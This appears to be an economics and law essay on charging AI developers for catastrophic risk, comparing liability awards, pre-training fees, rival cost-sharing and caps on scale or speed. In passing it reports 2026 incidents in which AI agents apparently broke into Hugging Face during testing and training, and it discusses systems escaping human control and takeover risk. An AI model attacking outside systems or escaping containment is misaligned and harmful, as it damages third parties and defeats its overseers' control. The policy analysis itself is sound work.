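A developer that lowers the chance of a small accident from 1 to 0.1 percent saves more than $11 billion, but the danger of extinction stays the same and there are fewer warnings. The developer gains nothing by making extinction less likely unless it cuts that risk about sixfold, because after any smaller cut the award would still bankrupt it.

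Weil (2026) expects this to matter less in practice because many precautions reduce both kinds of harm. For example, better containment would have prevented OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and would also make it harder for a more dangerous system to escape. This argument is good for containment but less convincing for training that teaches a system to avoid the mistakes people notice.

The proposal also doesn't cover harm that a developer causes by hurrying its rivals. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI feels pressure to move faster, takes less care and releases a system that does harm. No court would hold Meta liable, so Meta would pay nothing for making OpenAI less careful. Weil adds that the approach would work poorly if governments took over AI development, since a government can refuse to let people sue it and doesn't respond to costs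 as a company does.

### Charging a fee before training begins

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks Weil's awards would send developers a weak and confusing signal. Small accidents that resemble the catastrophe may be hard to find, courts would set very different amounts, and a developer might gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety. Trout proposes that the government insure AI developers against disaster and charge them for it in advance.

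Every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Only developers would be liable for disasters, and their liability would be strict, but the government would pay the damages. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would be surveyed regularly to estimate how likely it is.

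To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay the experts by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40 percent of experts rate a risk as serious but the average prediction was 25 percent, those who rated it as serious earn the bonus. People who hold a view tend to think it more common than other people do, so an expert who expects the others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too.

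Developers would want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout's main remedy is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers could still agree to understate one another's risks, but each could gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. Trout also proposes ensuring that most of the experts are independent, fining collusion heavily and rewarding whistleblowers.

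In principle, the fee could cover harms of any size, because the developer pays for the probability of harm before any harm occurs. The one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss would cost the developer $10 million, instead of a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion award. For the same chance of extinction, the fee would be $80 billion, which is about two-thirds of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 but a hundredth of the $8 trillion award. A developer that can't afford the fee can't train the model, whereas an award it can't afford comes too late to prevent the training.

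Victims might receive no more compensation under the scheme. Trout notes in a footnote that governments can't pay for existential harm either, so for extinction the program would be a tax, not insurance. The tax could still make the developer bear the full cost of the remaining risk (φ = 1), much as in Shavell's proposal for injurers to pay the state. But more than nine in ten of the people at risk live outside the United States, and a US fee would give them nothing in return for bearing that risk.

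To work, a fee charged before any harm has happened would need:

- the probability of catastrophe for each system, without an accident to learn from
- a value for the loss, including the value of human survival
- a unit to charge for, such as training runs, users or months of earlier release, that rises and falls with the risk
- a government that can detect every large training run and stop a developer that has not paid

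The fee uses the probability from the expert survey. The truth serum rewards experts for answering honestly, but honest experts can all be wrong. If they put the risk at one in a million and the true risk is one in 100,000, the fee gives a φ of only 0.1.

The choice of unit is just as important. Trout criticizes the fees that the US government charged nuclear plants for similar protection because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to take more care. A fee based on effective compute could have the same fault. In Trout's sample question, experts estimate the likelihood of a disaster for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Unless the survey also covered precautions, a developer that made such a model safer would pay no less, so the fee would give it no reason to do so.

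A charge for each training run also doesn't rise with wider use, so, like a fixed insurance premium, it doesn't make developers account for the added risk when they offset safety gains by expanding use. A second fee based on use would fix this, but regulators would have to work out how much of the danger comes from training a model and how much from releasing it.

Weil once argued for a carbon tax, but he doubts that a tax suits AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas one AI model can be far more dangerous than another of the same size. He adds that if regulators could measure a model's danger before release, they could decide whether to allow it. He concedes that a tax might still be useful if regulators didn't know the model's benefits, because a developer that expected large benefits could pay the tax and release it.

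Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, in which the government adds much more to projects that many developers support. In the standard version, a project ends up with $100 million if ten developers each give $1 million, but gets no top-up if a single developer gives $10 million. This favors research that helps the whole industry, such as better tests for deception. If the research lowers the experts' risk estimates, it also lowers everyone's fees, and developers will train more or larger models.

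In his later article on insurance, Trout doubts that a shortage of money is the main reason developers take too much risk. He asks whether OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident, and suspects they wouldn't. Industry leaders appear to believe that whoever wins the AI race will decide humanity's future. A fee would restrain them more than a reserve of the same size, because a company keeps its reserve if nothing goes wrong and never gets the fee back. But an investor who shared their belief might lend them the money to pay the fee.

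### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes that if a leading AI company caused a catastrophe that cost more than it could pay, the other leading companies would cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is. A formula would estimate riskiness from factors such as computing power, the size of a company's models and its revenue from AI. Friedman bases the proposal on US guaranty associations, in which insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that fails.

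Suppose five equal companies can each raise $2 trillion, and one of them causes an $8 trillion loss. It pays $2 trillion and goes bankrupt, and the other four pay $1.5 trillion each. Victims receive everything they are owed, whereas they would have received only a quarter if the company had been alone. However, the company that caused the loss still pays only a quarter of it. A precaution that lowered the chance of this catastrophe by one percentage point would save that company an expected $20 billion and the other four a combined $60 billion.

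The scheme therefore works mainly by giving rivals a reason to interfere with one another. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety tools and sign agreements on testing. They could also set up a joint insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done, and charge riskier members more. If that insurer priced the risk correctly, each company would pay in advance for the harm it would otherwise leave to the others. This would work like Trout's fee, except that rivals would set the price instead of a panel of experts. Rivals would know more about the technology, but they might use the price to hold back a competitor.

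Real companies could cover only part of a very large loss. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and it was seeking a valuation of $1.5 to $2 trillion when it listed its shares, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). Trout put Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the low trillions each in 2025. If those four are worth $2 trillion each, then together with OpenAI and Anthropic they are worth about $10 trillion, less than two-thirds of what the pandemic cost the United States. The six companies would raise far less than $10 trillion if they sold their shares and data centers all at once after a disaster. They could probably pay in full for a loss like Hurricane Katrina's, which Friedman puts at $125 billion.

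Friedman acknowledges that sharing the cost could make a company less careful. The simplest remedy is for the others to pay only after the company has spent everything it has, but bankrupting it might interrupt important safety work or send its staff to a less careful competitor. He suggests that the others could step in earlier, perhaps with loans that the company must repay.

The scheme also depends on the law holding a company liable. The companies behind the 2026 break-ins seem to have paid no damages, so there were none to share. Monitoring would require companies to show rivals work they now keep secret, and Friedman suggests exempting their safety agreements from competition law to remove any doubt that the agreements are legal. If the formula measures size instead of safety, it has the same fault as a fee for compute. The scheme would also be useless after extinction, because the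 rivals would be dead too.

The government could cover part of the remaining loss. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US government agreed to share the cost of terrorism claims, and according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), this gave private insurers the confidence to return to the market. Weil (2026) notes that the program caps payouts at $100 billion a year, which Congress could set higher for AI. Government cover helps victims, but it raises φ only if developers pay a price for it that reflects their risk, because otherwise taxpayers bear the loss.

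### What is human survival worth?

The $80 quadrillion value for extinction counts only people alive today. Someone who thinks a harm must be a harm to somebody may accept that limit, because people who are never born can't suffer a loss. Others think extinction is so bad mainly because it would prevent all the lives that might have followed. Weil mentions "all future civilization" among the things a developer would destroy, but his formula doesn't specify how to price it.

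The choice greatly affects the fee. If a life of 80 years is worth $10 million, a year of it is worth $125,000, and a year of life for 8 billion people is worth $1 quadrillion. The table uses a constant population and shows the effect of discounting, which gives each later year slightly less weight than the one before. The last column shows the largest risk of extinction for which a company worth $1.25 trillion could pay in full.

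| Who counts | Value of extinction | Fee for a one-in-a-million risk | Largest risk the company could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion | 1 in 64,000 |
| Everyone, discounted by 1% a year | $100 quadrillion | $100 billion | 1 in 80,000 |
| Everyone, discounted by 0.1% a year | $1,000 quadrillion | $1 trillion | 1 in 800,000 |
| Everyone in the next 10,000 years, no discounting | $10,000 quadrillion | $10 trillion | 1 in 8 million |

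At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, future generations hardly affect the fee, because someone born 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth as much as someone born today. Economists often discount money because they assume later generations will be richer, but it is much harder to justify counting a person's life for less because they are born later. Without discounting, the fee depends mostly on how long humanity would otherwise survive, which nobody knows.

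The price then determines whether offsetting is efficient. Suppose a developer expects to make $50 billion from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. The fee is $80 billion, so it doesn't build the system. If safety researchers halve the risk, the fee drops to $40 billion. The developer then builds the system, and the chance that it kills everyone rises from zero to one in two million.

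If only people alive today count, the world is $10 billion better off. If everyone counts and the right discount rate is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $500 billion, so the developer's φ is only 0.08. In that case, the safety work has left the world $450 billion worse off, because the developer would not have built the system without it.

Counting future generations also raises the value of anything that helps humanity survive. If the same system lowered the risk of extinction from pandemics by two in a million, it would make extinction less likely overall, and by the logic of the fee, the government should pay the developer. Any developer facing a trillion-dollar bill would have a strong reason to claim such a benefit, and the experts could not check that claim any better than they could check the risk.

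## Where harm cannot be priced, would limits on scale or speed work better?

A fee for catastrophic risk depends on a probability that nobody can check and a value for human survival that people disagree about. A government could instead cap the number of customers an AI agent serves or the computing power used to train it, or require a minimum wait before a more capable version comes out.

### Charging for harm or capping the activity

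A regulator that knew everything could use either a charge or a cap. If the bill-paying agent does $8 of harm per customer, a charge of $8 per customer makes the developer stop at two million customers, and a cap of two million has the same effect. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) points out that naming the right price is "neither easier nor harder" than naming the right quantity, since both take the same information. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a charge set too low leaves some of the harm unpriced. A $4 charge for $8 of harm, for example, amounts to a φ of 0.5.

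Weitzman asked whether a charge or a cap does better when the regulator has to guess. Suppose the agent's yearly benefit is equally likely to be 14q − q² or 10q − q² million dollars, and only the developer knows which. The developer pays no damages, so it will fill any cap. The table gives the best charge and the best cap for three kinds of harm, with welfare in millions of dollars.

| Harm | Best charge per customer | Customers under the charge (millions) | Average welfare | Best cap (millions) | Average welfare |
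|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 per customer | $4 | 5 or 3 | 17 | 4 | 16 |
| Rises with scale, 2q² million dollars in total | $8 | 3 or 1 | 11 | 2 | 12 |
| $7 per customer if the agent is very useful, $1 if it is less useful | $4 | 5 or 3 | 14 | 4 | 16 |

When each customer does the same harm, the charge wins because it lets the developer expand if the agent turns out to be useful. When each new customer does more harm than the last, expanding too far costs more than stopping too early, and the cap wins. If b is how fast the value of another customer falls as scale grows, h is how fast the harm from another customer rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value, the charge beats the cap by

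σ²(b − h)/(2b²).

Here b is 2 and σ² is 4, so the charge is $1 million better when h is 0 and $1 million worse when h is 4.

The regulator's uncertainty about harm doesn't appear in the formula. If the agent might do either $2 or $6 of harm per customer, a $4 charge and a cap of four million customers lead to the same scale and the same mistake. So uncertainty about how likely a catastrophe is is not by itself a reason to prefer a cap.

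The exception is the last row of the table, where the agent is most dangerous when it is most useful. A charge then leads the developer to expand furthest when it should hold back. This could easily happen with AI, because a system that is better at finding security flaws is more valuable both to those who fix them and to those who exploit them.

For catastrophes, the choice between a charge and a cap also depends on how risk grows with capability. If the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), as in the single-developer model, each step in capability adds less risk than the one before, which favors a charge. If it is 1 − C²/S, each step adds more, which favors a cap when the stakes are high enough. Nobody knows which formula is more accurate. A threshold beyond which a system could escape human control would strongly favor a cap. Weitzman thinks caps are generally better for avoiding very bad mistakes,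 because a small error in a charge can sometimes cause a large change in scale.

Charges look better than limits when there are many different companies, because those that gain most from expanding will expand most. This advantage matters less with only a handful of AI developers using similar technology.

A more flexible charge can beat both methods, as Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2002. In the second row of the table, the regulator could charge the developer 2q², the whole harm at whatever scale the developer chose. The developer would then serve 2.3 or 1.7 million customers, and welfare would average $12.3 million. A developer paying for all harm would face the same bill, but to set this charge the regulator has to know how harm grows with scale, which it doesn't for extinction.

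Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, warns that Weitzman's result assumes a regulator can assign probabilities to possible costs and damages. Other economists therefore look for the rule with the best worst case. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator that knows the average harm per use but not which users cause it. For a harmful product, the best rule is then a ceiling on how much each person can use. A tax on an AI coding tool might deter hobbyists but not the criminal who wants it most. If the regulator knew that the keenest users did less harm per use than others, a uniform tax could be better. Kang's ceiling applies to each user, so it supports limiting what one customer can do with an agent more than limiting the number of customers.

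### Where offsetting goes when one dimension is capped

A developer that pays for half the harm serves four million customers when the bill-paying agent does $8 of harm per customer, and five million after a safety gain lowers that to $4. Total expected harm falls from $32 million to $20 million. If a cap kept the number of customers at four million, total expected harm would fall to $16 million, and welfare would be $16 million instead of the $15 million without a cap. In the catastrophe model, a cap that held capability at 1 would let new safety work raise the chance of survival instead of lowering it.

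The cap has this effect only if it is lower than the level the developer would otherwise choose. A capability limit of 3 would not have stopped that developer from going from 1 to 3. A limit on estimated risk would not prevent offsetting either, just as a company's own fixed risk limit does not.

Developers can also respond to a rule by changing something it doesn't cover. Suppose a developer chooses its number of customers, n million, and how many months early to release the agent, m. Each customer adds r dollars of expected harm in each of those months, so total harm is rnm million dollars. The benefit is 12n − n² + 12m − m² million dollars, and the developer pays for half the harm.

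| Harm per customer per month | Cap on customers | Customers (millions) | Months early | Expected harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | None | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| $2 | 2 million | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| $1 | None | 4.8 | 4.8 | 23 |
| $1 | 2 million | 2 | 5.5 | 11 |

Under the cap, each month of early release exposes fewer customers, so the developer has less reason to wait and releases the agent a month earlier. Harm therefore falls to $20 million instead of $16 million. A safety gain then brings the release forward by another half a month. The cap still works fairly well here because harm depends on both scale and speed. It would reduce harm much less if most of the danger came from speed.

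The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, both use training compute as a stand-in for a model's capability and risk, as *Position* (2026) notes. A cap on training compute would leave a developer free to train more efficiently, run the finished model longer on each problem, or offer it to more people. *Position* raises a similar problem with taxing compute. A company that produced the same output with half the computing power would pay half the tax, even though its AI replaced just as much human work.

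A cap on customers would not cover a company's own use of its models, so it would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins, which happened during testing and training. The waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose would apply to internal use.

A cap on all of a company's computing power would be harder to get around, but it would also restrict safety research. In the University of Chicago model of the AGI race, reducing companies' resources can make development more dangerous when few companies are competing.

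### Limits when the developer knows more than the regulator

Regulators usually know less than developers about the systems they are limiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that best protects the public in the worst case, whatever the developer may learn. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer raises the technology's level step by step, cannot undo a step, and privately learns more about which it is along the way. For any given estimate of the danger, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, because it bears only part of the harm, gains more than society does, or is less averse to risk.

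In an invented example of the conflict, the next step brings a benefit of 10 if the technology is safe and a harm of 40 if it isn't, and the developer bears a quarter of the harm. The developer goes ahead if it is more than 50 percent sure of safety, but the step is worthwhile for society only above 80 percent. A developer that is 70 percent sure will continue when it should stop, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism".

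One paper proves that the best rule for the worst case is a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge for each step, and a hard limit. Without a charge per step, a developer stops early only when it has learned something bad enough that the regulator would want it to stop too. The hard limit stops a developer that is only weakly optimistic and would otherwise continue further than the regulator wants.

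A constant tax on each step can fail badly. The developer grows more confident if no disaster happens, and in the worst case it becomes just confident enough to keep paying the tax while the possible harm keeps growing, and the public's expected loss is unbounded. A tax that rises steeply enough avoids this, and a hard limit is the extreme form of such a tax.

The hard limit also stops a developer that has correctly learned that its technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose moving the limit as the regulator learns, but only in response to the regulator's own evidence, because accepting the developer's assurances would bring back weak optimism.

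Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add that people also learn about a technology by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. The rule that does best in the worst case is therefore a cap that can change from one period to the next. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has. A developer that stays below the cap does so because it expects to learn something useful, and its waiting also benefits the public. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such rule that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway.

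They also consider a harmful technology that can become safe over time, though this is harder at large scale. Scaling up slowly leaves time for safety research. The regulator would raise the cap as the technology became safer, so society would still use some of the safety gain to increase scale, but with the regulator setting the pace instead of the developer.

Both papers consider one developer and one capped dimension, so they don't cover offsetting in other dimensions or a rival that ignores the rule. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that pausing more powerful systems could buy time for breakthroughs in safety and governance, but describes competition as a recurring objection to American pauses. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also thought in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked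 Hugging Face, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looked premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

### Should liability or regulation come first?

Weil would put liability at the center of AI policy because it directly addresses the basic problem, that developers impose risks they don't bear. Once they pay for those risks, they can look for the cheapest way to reduce them. A regulator would have to find the right precautions while knowing less than the companies do, so some of its rules would be too strict and others too lax. Companies that expected to pay for harm would probably adopt the clearly worthwhile precautions without being required to.

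Weil also argues that rules are good at spreading established safety practices but poor at making companies search for new ones. This matters because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. He thinks no set of rules could ensure safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. Strict liability rewards companies for finding better methods. He would fill gaps with other policies, such as subsidies for safety research and perhaps direct regulation of models that anyone can download.

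Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, take the opposite view of which policy should fill the gaps, saying they would probably choose regulation if they had to choose. Lawsuits would miss many harms that victims can't trace, that a company can't pay for, or that involve no physical injury or property damage, such as election interference. Courts can also take years or decades to develop new rules, partly because most cases settle.

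They still want to rely on lawsuits until the United States regulates frontier AI, and to use them to supplement regulation afterwards. Courts can judge each case after the harm has occurred, and many courts are harder for an industry to influence than one agency. A company that breaks a safety rule would also risk having to pay its victims, because courts treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence.

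The two sides disagree more about precautions than about offsetting. Most safety standards regulate how careful developers are, so a developer that passes a required test can still release its model to as many people as it likes. A licensing system, which van der Merwe and colleagues mention as one option, could limit the scale or timing of releases, but only if regulators wrote those limits into the licenses.

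Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), raises a problem that would remain even if courts awarded the right damages. According to the abstract in The ALI Adviser, the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on developers to discover them. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits, partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people, but concludes that regulation, with government or independent experts investigating the risks, is "urgently required".

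### How limits can go wrong

A cap that was right when a regulator set it can become too strict. A cap of two million customers is right for the bill-paying agent at $8 of harm per customer, but keeping it after the developer adds the confirmation step would cost society $4 million a year. For a developer that pays for all harm, the cap also cuts the reward for inventing the confirmation step from $12 million to $8 million, because part of the reward would come from serving more customers.

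Raising the cap when the agent becomes safer would solve both problems. It would even give a developer that pays nothing for harm a reason to invest in safety, since moving from two to four million customers would earn it another $12 million. But this developer would earn the same $12 million if it merely convinced the regulator that the agent was safer.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how this could happen. A company under outside pressure tries to satisfy whoever is applying it. Outside assessors have to concentrate on risks they can explain to their audience, so the company concentrates on those too, and may neglect a cheaper measure that would reduce the real danger more.

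The essay considers a rule that forbids companies from imposing more than a fixed yearly risk of AI taking over. In principle, this would lead companies to choose the most efficient safety measures. In practice, the essay says the real risk is probably around 10 or 20 percent a year. No regulator who believed that figure would accept it, so the essay treats any assessment showing that a company complies as suspect.

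Regulators could choose limits that are easier to check. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, where it is very hard to measure the pollution that seeps into the ground but easy to check whether a mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, an inspector can count customers or check a release date more easily than estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But two models with the same number of customers may pose very different dangers.

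### Using liability and limits together

Liability could cover harms that courts can measure and developers can afford, and limits could cover the rest. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) note that their analysis also applies to whatever gap liability leaves between the developer's interests and the public's. Suppose the agent does $4 of harm per customer that victims can claim for and another $4 that nobody can claim for. Liability alone leads to four million customers and welfare of zero. Adding a cap of two million customers raises welfare to $4 million.

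Some companies would need limits for harms that others could pay for. OpenAI could probably pay for a $1 billion accident, but a start-up with the same model might not be able to. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance could set such limits without a regulator choosing a number. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer that couldn't buy it or raise enough money to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy the model.

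Some risks would fall under both policies, such as a risk of catastrophe covered by both a cap and Weil's punitive damages. Only the stricter policy would determine the developer's scale, so the restraint would not double, but mistakes would tend toward too much caution. If the right scale is two million customers, and the cap and the bill each independently lead to one or three million with equal chances, the developer serves 1.5 million on average. That bias may be welcome for a system that could cause a catastrophe but wasteful for an invoice tool.

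A limit could also weaken liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts usually treat following the regulations as necessary, but not sufficient, to avoid paying damages, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. Companies might ask for immunity in return for accepting a limit. With immunity, the developer of an agent that does $4 of claimable harm per customer would want six million customers instead of four million, and would expand until it reached the limit.

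Liability could in turn deprive regulators of the information they need to set limits. A developer that reported a near miss might face a lawsuit and a tighter cap, which would discourage it from reporting near misses or looking for them. Australia's plan to protect companies from some penalties if they report promptly would reduce this problem. Protecting them from victims' claims as well would encourage more reports, but victims would then bear more of the harm.
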